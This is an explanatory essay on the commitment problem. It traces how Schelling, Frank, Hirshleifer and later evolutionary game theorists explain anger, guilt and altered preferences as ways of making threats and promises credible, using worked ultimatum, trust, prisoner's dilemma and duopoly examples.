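# Why evolution secured commitment through emotions and preferences rather than better reasoning

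## The commitment problem and two ways to solve it

A commitment problem arises when an agent would gain by being bound to an act that it will later have no interest in performing. Promises and threats are everyday examples. A borrower who wants a loan now will want to keep the money when repayment is due. A shopkeeper wants thieves to believe that she will chase them across town, but once the goods are gone, the chase would take more time and effort than they are worth. The lender and the thief can predict this, so the lender refuses the loan and the thief steals. Economists, biologists and philosophers have studied how an agent might escape the problem, and several have proposed that human emotions such as anger and guilt evolved because they solve it.

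### Two small games

The usual tool for analysing the problem is backward induction, which means solving a game from its last move to its first, assuming each player will do what suits them best at each move. The two games considered here are one-shot games, which strangers play once, for money, with no effect on anyone's reputation. This restriction matters because people who expect to meet again have an ordinary reason to keep their word.

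In the ultimatum game, a proposer divides 4 euros, in whole euros, between himself and a responder. If she accepts, both take their shares. If she rejects, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any offer of 1 euro or more, since rejecting it would get her nothing. She is indifferent between accepting and rejecting an offer of 0. The proposer can predict this, so he offers her at most 1 euro, and offers 0 if he expects her to accept it.

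Suppose instead that something binds her to refuse any offer under 2 euros, and that the proposer knows it.

| Offer to the responder | Proposer gets, if she cares only about money | Proposer gets, if she must refuse offers under 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 or 0 (she is indifferent) | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

His best offer is now 2. If she had to refuse anything under 3, his best offer would be 3, since keeping 1 is better than keeping nothing. Only a demand for all 4 would fail, because he would get nothing either way and have no reason to meet it. Her gain comes entirely out of his share. She gets it because he expects her to refuse a lower offer, so she doesn't have to actually refuse one, which would cost her money.

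In the trust game, a trustor has 3 euros and either keeps them or hands them all to a trustee. If he hands them over, the money doubles, so she receives 6 euros and can return 0, 2, 4 or 6. A trustee who cares only about money returns nothing. The trustor foresees this and keeps his 3 euros, which leaves her with nothing. If she were bound to return 4 and he knew it, he would hand the money over. He would finish with 4 euros and she with 2, so both would be better off. Binding her to return 2 would not work, because he would lose a euro by trusting her, and binding her to return 6 would leave her no better off than before.

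In both games, the player who moves last gains by giving up an option, because the first player then acts differently. The responder's threat costs her money only if it fails, whereas the trustee has to pay each time her promise succeeds. She returns 4 of the 6 euros she already holds, though she could keep them all. An account of how people bind themselves has to cover both cases.

### Schelling on binding oneself

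The economist Thomas Schelling turned this observation into a general theory of bargaining. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea came to him in graduate school, while he was reading reviews of the founding book of game theory.

In one of his examples, a buyer wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. If he announces that he will go no higher, the seller won't believe him, because the seller knows he would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. His announcement is now true, and the seller has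 to choose between accepting $16,000 and keeping the house.

Threats and promises follow the same pattern. Schelling pointed out that someone who threatens an act that would hurt both sides has no incentive to carry it out, either before or after the event, but does have an incentive to be bound to it. His example for promises was the "right" to be sued, which textbooks list among the privileges of corporations. A company would find it hard to borrow if no one could sue it, even though nobody wants a lawsuit.

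Such devices have to be hard to undo, and the other side has to see them. The bet on the house is weak on the first count, since the seller can seek out the third party and offer him a modest sum to release the buyer. And a bet that the seller never hears of only costs the buyer his flexibility. Sometimes no device is available at all. Schelling's case is a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go, and a prisoner who would gladly swear never to inform on him. Both would gain from a binding promise, and they may search desperately for a way to make one. (His suggestion is that the prisoner commit some crime in front of the kidnapper, to give him material for blackmail.)

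Bets and contracts bind an agent from outside by removing options or penalizing them. A general who burns his bridges to show the enemy that he cannot retreat is also bound from outside. Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, compare these cases with an enraged house seller who will wreck the deal if the buyer offers too little. The seller's commitment is internal, since no law or physical barrier enforces it. Fessler and Quintelier, in *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos*, call commitment objective when the world imposes the consequences of backing out, such as a penalty or a loss of reputation, and subjective when the consequences arise inside the person, mostly as unpleasant emotion.

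Schelling had already touched on the internal kind in 1956. He observed that a man who threatens to stab himself on the porch unless the householder gives him $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. Someone making a threat might also pretend to want revenge so much that he would accept the harm to himself, although Schelling thought this was easiest for people who really are vengeful. Internal commitment would also solve the problem of the kidnapper and his prisoner. If the prisoner could not bear to break his word, and the kidnapper could tell, they would not need a court to enforce the promise.

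### Wanting differently and deciding differently

Internal binding can change either an agent's motives or its decision procedure, the rule by which it chooses an act based on its preferences and beliefs, while leaving the other unchanged. Changing the motives means giving the agent a preference or emotion that makes it want something other than its own fitness or material payoff.

Altered motives can be expressed in numbers. Suppose the trustee feels guilty whenever the trustor ends up with less than he handed over, and this guilt is as bad for her as losing 5 euros. Keeping all 6 is then worth 1 to her, returning 2 is worth minus 1, returning 4 is worth 2, and returning everything is worth 0. She therefore returns 4, as she would with any guilt worth more than 4 euros. Her reasoning is ordinary, and the trustor can still predict her choice by backward induction if he counts her guilt as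 well as her earnings. Likewise, a responder will refuse an offer of 1 euro if accepting the insult hurts her more than a euro is worth.

The new preference does not have to be an emotion. *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* (2022) examines players who commit themselves by sorting payoffs into rough categories and treating all payoffs in a category as equal. For example, a responder who sees any amount under 2 euros as equivalent to zero loses nothing she values when she refuses an offer of 1 euro.

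An agent with an altered decision procedure wants the money as much as anyone but returns the 4 euros anyway. Philosophers and decision theorists have proposed several rules that would produce this result. David Gauthier defended one, constrained maximisation, in his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*. It means cooperating with those disposed to cooperate, even when defecting would benefit the agent more. Resolute choice, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) traces to Edward McClennen and Gauthier among others, means carrying out a plan because it was the best plan when adopted, without any change in preferences. An updateless policy, the subject of LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, means acting on the rule that would have been best to adopt before learning which situation one is in.

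*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) uses the phrase "costless commitment" for what such rules offer. Its example is a version of the trust game in which a driver will take an agent stranded in the desert to town only if he expects payment on arrival. An agent that always picks the best act at the moment of choice knows that it won't pay once it is in town, so it needs some device to bind it. An agent that follows functional decision theory, a close relative of the updateless policy, pays without such a device. A driver who predicts well will know this, but the commitment is only as good as his predictions. In *Ultimatum Game*, the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky works through the other game with a pot of $10. If an ordinary proposer can compute an updateless responder's reply in advance, the responder refuses everything under $9, without anger or a taste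 for fairness, and the proposer offers $9.

Agents of the two kinds can behave identically in these games but differently elsewhere. Suppose a lottery, not the proposer, fixes the split at 3 euros for the proposer and 1 for the responder. No policy of the responder's could have influenced the draw, so an updateless responder takes the euro. Yudkowsky compares this to a field that yields an "unfair" amount of grain, which it would be silly to refuse. But a responder whose altered motive is a strong dislike of getting less than the other player will refuse the euro even when a lottery sets the split.

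Some dispute that there is a clean line between motives and procedures. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh (1989) asked what a constrained maximiser's disposition to cooperate consists of. It might be a new preference for cooperating with like-minded people, strong enough to outweigh the gain from cheating them. The cooperation is then voluntary, but nothing constrains the agent, because she is doing what she most wants. Or the disposition might be a fixed mechanism, such as a habit or a compulsion, that makes her cooperate whatever she prefers at the time. That does constrain her, but MacIntosh argued that the act is then no longer voluntary or rational. He thought these were the only two options and favoured the new preference.

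If he is right, deciding differently is either really just wanting differently or a kind of reflex. Gauthier and McClennen would disagree, because they think a rational agent follows the deliberative procedure that best serves its concerns, even when that procedure does not pick the best single act. The objection has less force for a question about evolution, which concerns the mechanism that produces the behaviour, whether or not the behaviour is rational.

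### Selection without foresight

The buyer who makes the bet chooses the device after seeing its advantage, but people don't choose their capacity for guilt. This is partly why Fessler and Quintelier avoid calling emotions commitment devices, a phrase that divides a person into a strategist who plans and a second self who feels. An evolutionary account doesn't need this division, because natural selection can favor emotions for their advantages without anyone planning it.

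Selection works through fitness, which means reproductive success or, in the models, the material payoff that decides which types spread. *Evolutionary Games* explains that a strategy, which in ordinary game theory is a deliberate course of action, becomes an inheritable trait, and the payoff becomes average reproductive success. A trait's success may depend on which traits others in the population have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* takes its first example from R. A. Fisher, who in 1930 used expected numbers of grandchildren to explain why so many species have about as many males as females. A parent can expect more grandchildren from sons when males are scarce and from daughters when females are scarce.

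Suppose the euros in the trust game stand for offspring and trustors can tell trustees apart. Trustees who would keep everything get 0 from each encounter because nobody trusts them, while those whose guilt makes them return 4 get 2. The guilt-prone trustees leave more descendants, so their trait spreads without anyone, including its carriers, needing to understand its advantage. Similarly, Reed and DeScioli note that disgust kept people away from pathogens long before anyone knew that microorganisms existed. Selection "chose" guilt only in the sense that guilt spread more than the other variants that mutation happened to produce.

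A trustee who feels no guilt but returns 4 euros as a matter of policy also gets 2. Selection works on payoffs, so neither she nor the guilty trustee has an advantage within this game. If anything favoured emotions, it must lie outside the game. Perhaps mutation supplied only emotional variants, or a reasoning procedure takes more resources to build and run. The two kinds of agent might also fare differently in other situations, as with the lottery.

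Another possibility is that other people can read an agent's preferences more easily than its decision procedure, or the reverse. Observability, the degree to which others can tell what an agent's preferences or decision procedure are, matters for both solutions. If trustors cannot tell trustees apart and hand over the money regardless, the guilt-prone trustee still gets 2 while the selfish one gets 6, and selection removes guilt. Even when trustors do look, a mimic, who shows the signs of commitment without being committed, also gets 6.

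People in experiments often refuse low offers and send back money they could keep. Researchers disagree about whether this behaviour is commitment and, if it is, why evolution secured it through emotions and preferences rather than better reasoning. The economists Robert Frank and Jack Hirshleifer hold that anger, guilt and similar emotions evolved because being known to have them makes threats and promises believable. In the indirect evolutionary approach, preferences determine behaviour, behaviour determines fitness, and fitness determines which preferences spread. Theorists who use this approach hold that selection favours altered motives only under particular conditions, which they try to state exactly. Sceptics think that the behaviour is not commitment. Others accept that it is, and hold that evolution relied on motives because it could not build better reasoning. Defenders of constrained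 maximisation, resolute choice and updateless policies maintain that a different way of reasoning can bind an agent equally well without changing what it wants.

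## Emotions as guarantees of threats and promises

In the winter of 1981, the economist Robert Frank drafted a paper on how an emotional disposition might benefit the person who has it, believing the idea was original. As he recalls in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), he later learned that Schelling had outlined a version of it in a short 1978 piece, that George Akerlof had published a clearer statement in 1983, and that Jack Hirshleifer had gone further in 1984. None of them, though, had asked how other people could tell that someone has such a disposition. Frank's model mainly addresses that question, while Hirshleifer's mainly addresses which emotions could guarantee threats and promises.

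### A briefcase worth $200

Frank's first example is a threat. Jones has a leather briefcase worth $200, and Smith wants it. If Smith steals it, Jones can go to court, recover the briefcase and send Smith to jail for 60 days, but the day in court will cost him $300 in lost earnings. Jones is about to move to a distant city, so he has no reason to protect a reputation for toughness. Suing would leave him $100 worse off than letting the matter drop. If Smith knows this and believes Jones acts only in his own interest, he will steal the briefcase.

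Now suppose that theft makes Jones so angry that he would give up a day's pay, or even a week's, to see justice done. If Smith knows this, he leaves the briefcase alone, and Jones never loses the $300. Jones's anger commits him just as the bet committed the house buyer in Schelling's example, except that Jones didn't have to arrange it.

Frank applies the same reasoning to unease about cheating and hatred of unfair deals, which commit people in situations like the trust game and the ultimatum game. He compares such feelings to a tax. Jones can still decide not to sue, just as a hungry man can decide not to eat, but he then has to live with his resentment. How firmly he is committed therefore depends on how strong the feeling is. If giving up his revenge feels as bad to Jones as losing $150, he will sue. If it feels only as bad as losing $50, he won't, and Smith can steal safely.

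Frank uses "rational" to mean self-interested. He remarks that nothing important depends on this definition, but it matters for the question of why evolution used emotions. When he writes that rational action cannot solve a commitment problem, he means that an agent cannot solve it by choosing whatever serves her own interest at each moment. This leaves open whether an agent with a different decision procedure could solve it.

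### Cooperators, defectors and the price of a closer look

If honesty attracts partners, a person gains even more by looking honest and then cheating them. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, built a model in which tastes emerge because they help solve commitment problems. His example is blushing, which embarrasses a liar but gives someone known to blush an advantage when others need to trust her.

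The theory divides people into cooperators, who have a conscience and keep their side of a bargain, and defectors, who cheat whenever they can get away with it. They meet in pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by cheating, whatever the other does, but both earn more if neither cheats than if both do. Suppose two cooperators earn 4 each, two defectors earn 2 each, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 6 and the cooperator nothing. Those who earn more leave more offspring. Let *h* be the share of cooperators in the population.

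If nobody can tell cooperators from defectors, people pair up at random. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability *h*, so she earns 4*h* on average. A defector earns 6*h* + 2(1 − *h*) = 2 + 4*h*, which is always 2 more, so cooperators die out. If everyone can tell the types apart at a glance, cooperators pair only with each other and earn 4. Defectors are left to pair with each other and earn 2, so they die out. Living Economics, an educational website, illustrates this second case with a world in which every defector is born with a letter D on the forehead.

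Actual societies contain both types. Frank argues that this is because people can tell them apart, but only with effort. Suppose that examining possible partners closely enough to be sure of finding another cooperator lowers a cooperator's payoff by 1. She then earns 4 − 1 = 3. If she doesn't examine them, she earns 4*h* on average, where *h* is the share of cooperators in the population. She is indifferent when 4*h* = 3, so when *h* is 75%.

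| Situation | A cooperator earns | A defector earns | Share of cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| The types look alike | 4*h* | 2 + 4*h* | Falls to zero |
| The types differ visibly, and looking is free | 4 | 2 | Rises to 100% |
| Checking costs 1, and *h* is above 75% | 4*h* (nobody checks) | 2 + 4*h* | Falls towards 75% |
| Checking costs 1, and *h* is below 75% | 3 (everybody checks) | 2 | Rises towards 75% |

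The population settles at 75% honest people. When nearly everyone is honest, people stop checking and cheats prosper, until cheats become so common that people start checking again and cheats lose their victims.

For the share of cooperators to stay at 75%, defectors must earn 3 as well. They would earn 5 if nobody checked and 2 if everybody did, so some cooperators must check while others don't. Suppose a group of 24 has 12 careful cooperators, who check, 6 trusting cooperators, who don't, and 6 defectors. The careful cooperators accept any cooperator as a partner, so on average 8 of them pair with each other and 4 with trusting ones. That leaves 2 trusting cooperators and 6 defectors, who pair up at random. In a large population with these proportions, a defector meets a cooperator a quarter of the time and earns 3 on average. A trusting cooperator earns 4 if a careful one picks her, which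 happens two times in three, and 1 on average if not, so she also averages 3, without checking anyone, because she benefits from the checks others make.

Honest people benefit when checking others takes less from their payoff. If it took 0.4, cooperators would find checking worthwhile as soon as their share of the population fell below 90%. If it took more than 2, checking would leave them worse off than defectors who deal with one another, and they would die out. Frank also expects more scrutiny to evolve where meeting a cheat does more damage. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* similarly concludes that cheats should put more effort into manipulation when they stand to gain more.

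In this example a close look is always accurate, but Frank doesn't claim that the signs people actually give are that reliable. He compares them to a forecast of a 20% chance of rain, which helps someone planning a day outdoors even though it leaves the weather uncertain. How accurate the signs must be depends on the payoffs. Suppose that looking is free but fallible, so that a cooperator ends up with a cooperative partner with probability *a*, and a defector does so with probability *b*. Cooperators then earn 4*a* and defectors 2 + 4*b*, so cooperators do better only if *a* exceeds *b* by more than one half. If 80% of cooperators found a cooperative partner, they would do better only if fewer than 30% of defectors also found one. A slight tendency to blush would not meet this standard, which is demanding because a cooperator here gives up 2 to provide a benefit of 4. If she gave up only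 0.4, a difference of just over ten percentage points would be enough.

In *Emotions as strategic signals* (2004), Ross and Dumouchel object to the choice of game. They accept that emotions can commit people in assurance games, where each player wants to cooperate if the other will, but deny that emotions can do so in prisoner's dilemmas.

To persuade readers that they can judge character, Frank asks them to imagine losing an envelope at a concert, with $1,000 inside and their name on the front. He then asks whether they know anyone outside their family who would certainly return it. Most people say they do. They can hardly have learned this from experience, because they would never have found out if that person had kept a lost envelope before. They rely instead on a belief that keeping the money would make him miserable. Frank grants that they may be wrong about him. He concludes only that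 they already accept the main premise of his theory. Experimenters have since tested whether that premise is true.

### Replying to what the other person did

In *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*, circulated in 1984 and published in 1987, Hirshleifer asked what an emotion has to be like to change someone else's behaviour. *The Affections and the Passions* (Hirshleifer 1993) distinguished two kinds of emotion, both of which alter a person's motives. Affections are lasting goodwill or ill will towards a particular person. Passions, such as anger and gratitude, are responses to that person's latest action and change with it.

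A small game shows why this matters. A man and a woman have 6 euros each, and he moves first. He can leave her alone, help her (he loses 2 euros and she gains 4), or take from her (he gains 3 and she loses 4). She can then do nothing, reward him (she loses 2 and he gains 4), or punish him (she loses 1 and he loses 4). If she cares only about money, she does nothing in every case. He foresees this and takes from her, so he finishes with 9 euros and she with 2.

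Emotions make her care how much money he has. She will pay 2 euros to give him 4 if each euro he has is worth more than 50 cents to her, and she will pay 1 euro to deprive him of 4 if each euro he has bothers her more than losing 25 cents would. The table shows how much he would end up with after each of his moves and her response.

| What she feels | If he helps | If he leaves her alone | If he takes | His choice | She finishes with |
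|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 6 | 9 | Takes | 2 |
| Anger at taking | 4 | 6 | 5 | Leaves her alone | 6 |
| Gratitude for help | 8 | 6 | 9 | Takes | 2 |
| Both anger and gratitude | 8 | 6 | 5 | Helps | 8 |
| Constant goodwill | 8 | 10 | 13 | Takes | 0 |
| Constant spite | 0 | 2 | 5 | Takes | 1 |

Her anger guarantees a threat to punish him if he takes from her, and her gratitude guarantees a promise to repay him if he helps. Anger alone protects her 6 euros but gives him no reason to help. With gratitude alone, he still takes, because taking brings him 9 euros and helping brings him only 8. If she is capable of both, he helps her and each finishes with 8 euros.

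Constant goodwill or constant spite leaves her worse off than having no feelings. Goodwill adds 4 euros to his total and spite subtracts 4 euros, whatever he does, so taking is still his best move. Her reply can influence his choice only if it depends on what he does.

In other games, as Hirshleifer agrees, goodwill sometimes induces a selfish person to cooperate. Gary Becker described the best-known case in 1974, in which a mother always evens out her income and her son's. Even a selfish son will not grab 10 euros by an act that costs her 30, because the family would lose 20 and he would bear half of that. This works only if she hands out the money after he has acted. Hirshleifer's example of benevolence that fails is King Lear, who gives away his kingdom at the start of the play and has nothing left to offer or withhold when two of his daughters turn on him.

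Hirshleifer notes that the pleasure a vengeful person takes in revenge does not help her trait spread, since only material payoffs affect whether it spreads. He examined a player he called Silver Rule, a relative of the strategy Tit for Tat, who repays both friendly and unfriendly acts in kind. Silver Rule loses to rational, self-interested players unless it is likely enough to detect them. Frank's account requires that others can read the emotional player, and this result adds that the emotional player must also be able to read them.

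Later economists have modeled emotions as depending on what people expected as well as on what happened. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020) survey this work in *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, and *Credible Threats* (2025) applies it to threats that people put into words. In one game, the first player can share, which gives him 7 and the second player 13, or grab. If he grabs, she can accept 3 and leave him with 17, or punish him so that both get nothing. Standard theory predicts that threatening to punish him makes no difference, because she would still have to give up 3 to do it. But if anger comes from frustration, a grab will anger her more when she expected 13. After threatening him, she may expect him to share, and if he grabs instead, her frustration could make her angry enough to carry out the threat.

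### Why the binding has to be involuntary

Suppose Jones could turn his anger off. Once the briefcase was gone, he would compare the $300 cost of suing with the briefcase's $200 value and turn his anger off, and Smith would know this in advance. Deciding calmly beforehand that he will always sue would not help Jones if he could decide again after the theft, because the same calculation would lead him not to sue.

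In *How the Mind Works*, Pinker (1997) compares anger of this kind to the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, a network of buried bombs that explodes automatically if anyone attacks the Soviet Union or tries to disarm the bombs. He argues that the intellect gives up control to the passions because "only if the passions are in control can they be credible guarantors".

This claim is stronger than Frank's. The machine cannot be dissuaded, whereas Frank's Jones can overcome his anger if he is willing to put up with the resentment. Frank's version fits people better, since they sometimes let an insult go unanswered. It is also enough for the theory, as long as the resentment would be worse than the cost of acting. But it implies that the guarantee will fail when enough is at stake. Frank notes that most people think they know far more acquaintances who would return $100 than $1,000,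 and that someone who would return $1,000 without hesitation might still keep $50,000.

An emotion must also be hard to produce at will. Otherwise people could fake rage to frighten off their enemies, then skip the costly revenge if the display failed. This requirement is separate from being unable to turn the emotion off. A man might be unable to control his anger and yet hide it perfectly, or blush whenever he lies and go on lying. Pinker guesses that selection tied the emotions to bodily systems that already ran without conscious control, such as those that regulate heartbeat, sweating and blood flow. Observers could then trust a flushed face or a trembling voice, because faking them would require voluntary control of those systems. He calls the theory unproven.

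Frank's account of romantic love, as Pinker retells it, draws on both requirements. People looking for a partner eventually settle for the best one they have found, and both partners know that someone better may come along. A partner who had chosen by calculation would then leave, so it would be foolish to raise children with him. Landlords and tenants have a similar problem, because each spends money on a flat that the other might abandon or reclaim, and they solve it by signing a lease that is expensive to break. Before there were marriage laws, love could serve the same purpose. Because the lover did not decide to fall in love, he cannot decide to stop. A rival with better looks or more money does not tempt him, since those qualities did not cause his love. His sleepless nights and lost appetite are also hard to fake.

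The same inflexibility makes people carry out threats that have already failed. Frank begins his first chapter with the feud between the Hatfields and the McCoys, two families on the border of Kentucky and West Virginia who killed one another for more than 35 years. Either family could have ended it by leaving the latest attack unavenged. He also points out that Britain could have given every Falkland Islander a Scottish castle and a generous pension for less than it spent on the war with Argentina. These cases fit the theory, because anger that faded once deterrence had failed would deter nobody. But they are weak evidence for it, since someone who thought vengefulness was simply a defect would expect them too.

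### A counterweight to impatience

In the briefcase example, Jones really does lose more from revenge than he gains. Frank makes another argument about situations in which honesty is more beneficial in the long run, but people are tempted to cheat because the gain comes sooner than the loss. Collins (2012) explains in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* that emotions matter most in these situations for people with a high discount rate, who give future gains and losses much less weight than present ones.

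Suppose a trader can gain 10 today by cheating a customer, but will lose 16 next year when other customers find out. If she counts next year's money at half its value, the loss looks like 8 to her, and she cheats. If cheating also makes her feel guilty today, and the guilt is as bad as losing 3, the total loss looks like 11 and she stays honest. She ends up 6 better off than if she had cheated. The guilt works even if nobody knows about it, as long as customers eventually learn how she behaves. This is not a commitment problem in the strict sense, because honesty is in her interest when the time comes, even though she undervalues it.

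Selection might have made people more patient instead of giving them guilt. Collins reads Frank as replying that evolution modifies what already exists and does not arrive at perfect solutions. He offers a history that he says might not be true. Before people had many chances to trade repeatedly, cheating had few long-term consequences, so impatience was useful. Once such chances became common, guilt restrained people in their dealings with one another but left their impatience intact for circumstances where it still helped.

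Collins also thinks Frank underrates calculation. People adjust their honesty to the chance of being caught, and those with higher IQs are more trustworthy although, he would argue, they are no more emotional. If that is right, better reasoning could replace the trader's guilt. But it could not replace Jones's anger in the same way, because the more accurately Jones works out the costs and benefits after the theft, the more certain he will be that suing loses him $100.

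### Who has to see the emotion

Jones's anger, the grateful reply and the cooperator's conscience protect or enrich their owners only if other people anticipate them, because they work by changing what those people do. Frank tells of a young man who sat drugged and expressionless on some steps during a political rally at Berkeley. An Irish setter came out of the crowd, walked around him and urinated on his back. In Frank's view, the young man's mistake was failing to show the dog beforehand that he might get angry, since anger would have been useless once his shirt was wet.

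Frank extends this to behaviour that nobody witnesses. A traveller who will never return to a restaurant saves money by leaving no tip, and no one he knows will hear about it. Frank argues for tipping anyway because character depends partly on practice. People who often take such opportunities find it hard to keep an honest disposition, and acquaintances may notice the change without ever learning about the tip. Frank came to think of paying his own taxes in this way, although he isn't certain it brings him more than he could safely have kept. He thinks that some of these emotions are innate, but writes that they would work equally well if people acquired them through culture, provided that those who have them generally look different from those who don't.

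If Smith knows only that most people would sue over a stolen briefcase, he may leave all briefcases alone, including those of the few who wouldn't sue. This would explain his restraint, but not why anger survives. The calm minority would enjoy the same protection, and would save $100 each time a thief stole from them anyway. Pinker describes their temptation to let others be doomsday machines and profit from the terror they spread. Selection would then favour calm people until too few angry ones remained to deter thieves. Anger can keep its advantage only if thieves avoid angry people more than calm ones, which requires some way of telling them apart.

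## When selection favours preferences that differ from fitness

Economists used to appeal to evolution to defend the opposite view. Armen Alchian in 1950 and Milton Friedman in 1953 argued that competition drives out firms that fail to maximise profit, even if nobody in the surviving firms is trying to maximise anything. If selection treated people the same way, it would leave only those who care solely about their own fitness, and Jones's anger would be an oddity that happens to be useful against thieves. Frank and Hirshleifer each worked with a few games and a few emotions. Since the 1990s, economists have tried to find out how general the advantage of altered motives is by letting preferences evolve in their models and working out which ones spread.

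### Letting preferences evolve

Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced the indirect evolutionary approach in 1992, and Güth and Hartmut Kliemt gave it that name in 1998, according to Alger and Weibull's survey *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (2018). In this approach, an individual inherits a preference and works out what to do, whereas in older evolutionary game theory she inherits an act, such as fighting or returning money.

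In the trust game, suppose some trustees are prone to guilt, others are not, and trustors can tell them apart. The players reach a Nash equilibrium, in which each does what best satisfies their own preferences given what the other does. The modeller then counts only the euros, not the guilt, so guilt-prone trustees get 2 and the others get 0. The share of guilt-prone trustees rises, either because they have more offspring or because other people imitate them, and the process repeats with the new shares.

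Modellers test whether a preference would last by supposing that everyone has it, adding a few newcomers with a different one, and comparing the two groups' average fitness. The preference is stable if the newcomers always have lower fitness while they are rare. The test assumes that people adjust their behaviour much faster than selection changes their preferences.

In Güth and Yaari's example, two players knew each other's preferences, and selection favoured a preference for reciprocity. Güth and Kliemt found that trustworthiness could also be stable, provided others could see it.

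### Two sellers

A market with two sellers is a good test of Friedman's argument. The sellers bring quantities *q*₁ and *q*₂ of the same goods, and each unit sells for 1 − *q*₁ − *q*₂. The goods cost nothing to produce, so the first seller's profit is *q*₁(1 − *q*₁ − *q*₂), and her profit is her fitness. If both sellers care only about profit, her best quantity is (1 − *q*₂)/2 and the second seller's is (1 − *q*₁)/2. Both conditions hold when each brings 1/3, and each then earns 1/9.

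Suppose she also enjoys selling, as if every unit she sold were worth an extra *t* to her. Her best quantity becomes (1 + *t* − *q*₂)/2. If he knows this, he expects her to bring more and brings less himself, because extra goods would push the price down further. Solving the two conditions shows that she brings (1 + 2*t*)/3 and he brings (1 − *t*)/3, at a price of (1 − *t*)/3. Her fitness is her quantity times the price, or (1 + 2*t*)(1 − *t*)/9, which is highest when *t* is 1/4. She then brings 1/2, he brings 1/4, and she earns 1/8.

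A seller who cared only about profit would also earn 1/8 if she could put her goods on the market before her rival decided how much to bring. The taste for selling works like one of Schelling's commitment devices, because it makes her rival sure of her quantity before he chooses his own.

If he can't see her taste, he brings 1/3, as he would against anyone else. She still brings too much, 1/3 + *t*/2, and the price falls to 1/3 − *t*/2. Her fitness is 1/9 − *t*²/4, so any taste for selling costs her money.

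His preferences can evolve too. If he values each sale at *s*, her best *t* is (1 − *s*)/4, and likewise his best *s* is (1 − *t*)/4. The two values are in balance when both are 1/5. Each seller then brings 2/5, and the price drops to 1/5. Customers gain from the lower price, but each seller earns 2/25, which is 28% less than if neither had evolved a taste for selling.

| Who values sales | She brings | He brings | She earns | He earns |
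|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| She does (*t* = 1/4), and he sees it | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| She does (*t* = 1/4), and he doesn't see it | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.095 | 0.069 |
| Both do (*t* = 1/5), and both see it | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Only he does (*t* = 1/5), and she sees it | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.071 | 0.124 |

The last row shows that neither seller would gain by going back alone. A seller who lost her taste for selling while her rival kept his would earn 0.071 instead of 0.080.

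Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2005), in *The Dynamic Evolution of Preferences*, analysed a more general version of this market. They treated *t* as overconfidence, because a seller who overestimates demand by *t* brings exactly as much as one who enjoys selling. They proved that the population ends up at a single value of *t* if it starts with a full range of values and fitter types always grow faster than less fit ones. For these two sellers, that value is 1/5. This result is stronger than a proof of stability, which would show only that the taste persists once everybody has it.

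### Almost every game

The sellers illustrate a much wider result. In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) proved that in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's goals, some amount of the distortion raises her fitness. A population will therefore not converge on people who care only about fitness.

The proof depends on the relative size of two effects. When a seller is already selling her most profitable quantity, a small change in either direction barely reduces her profit if her rival does not react. But when she sells more, her rival sells less, in proportion to her increase. Suppose *t* is 0.01. Her taste for selling would reduce her profit by 0.000025 if he did not react. Because he does, her profit rises by 0.0011, over 40 times as much. Any player whose small bias changes what others do, in a way that affects her, can gain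 like this.

"Some amount" of distortion can be positive or negative, because each kind of distortion lies on a scale that runs through zero, for example from spite through indifference to altruism. The theorem shows that zero is not the best point on the scale, but not which side is better. A little spite would help in cases where a little altruism would hurt.

*The Dynamic Evolution of Preferences* gives a rule for whether selection favours a trait, under somewhat stricter conditions. The rule multiplies three signs: whether the other player's act helps (plus) or harms (minus) the player with the trait, whether he does more (plus) or less (minus) of it when she does more, and whether the trait makes her do more (plus) or less (minus). Selection favours the trait if the product is positive and works against it if the product is negative. In the market, his sales harm her (minus), he sells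 less when she sells more (minus), and her taste makes her sell more (plus), so the product is positive and selection favours the taste.

The rule gives different results for altruism in the market and in a joint hunt. Suppose two hunters put in efforts *x* and *y*, and the first hunter's payoff is *x*(1 + 0.4*y* − *x*), so each hunter's effort yields more when the other works harder. Selfish hunters each put in 0.625 and earn 0.391. But selection favours hunters who value each unit of their partner's payoff at a quarter of their own, and they each put in 0.667 and earn 0.4. Both hunters benefit from this altruism, whereas the sellers' taste for selling harmed both sellers. Alger and Weibull suggest that a population that lived on big game might therefore have evolved more altruism than one that gathered roots and berries, because one gatherer's success can leave less for the rest.

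While altruists are rare, almost everyone they meet is selfish, so they gain from how selfish partners respond to them rather than from meeting other altruists. A selfish partner who knows he is hunting with an altruist expects more effort from her, and so finds it worthwhile to work harder himself.

The theorem's generality limits how much it helps explain why people feel guilt and anger, because it also covers conscience, malice, overconfidence and a fondness for selling. The theorem makes preferences that differ from fitness unsurprising, but an explanation of guilt must still show that the games our ancestors played rewarded guilt in particular.

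"Almost every" also has a technical meaning here. The exceptions are games that an arbitrarily small change in the payoffs would turn into ordinary cases, but some of these exceptions are common in life. A woman who forages alone gains nothing from a distorted view of which berries are worth picking, because no one else's behaviour depends on it. The theorem also puts no lower limit on how much a distortion is worth.

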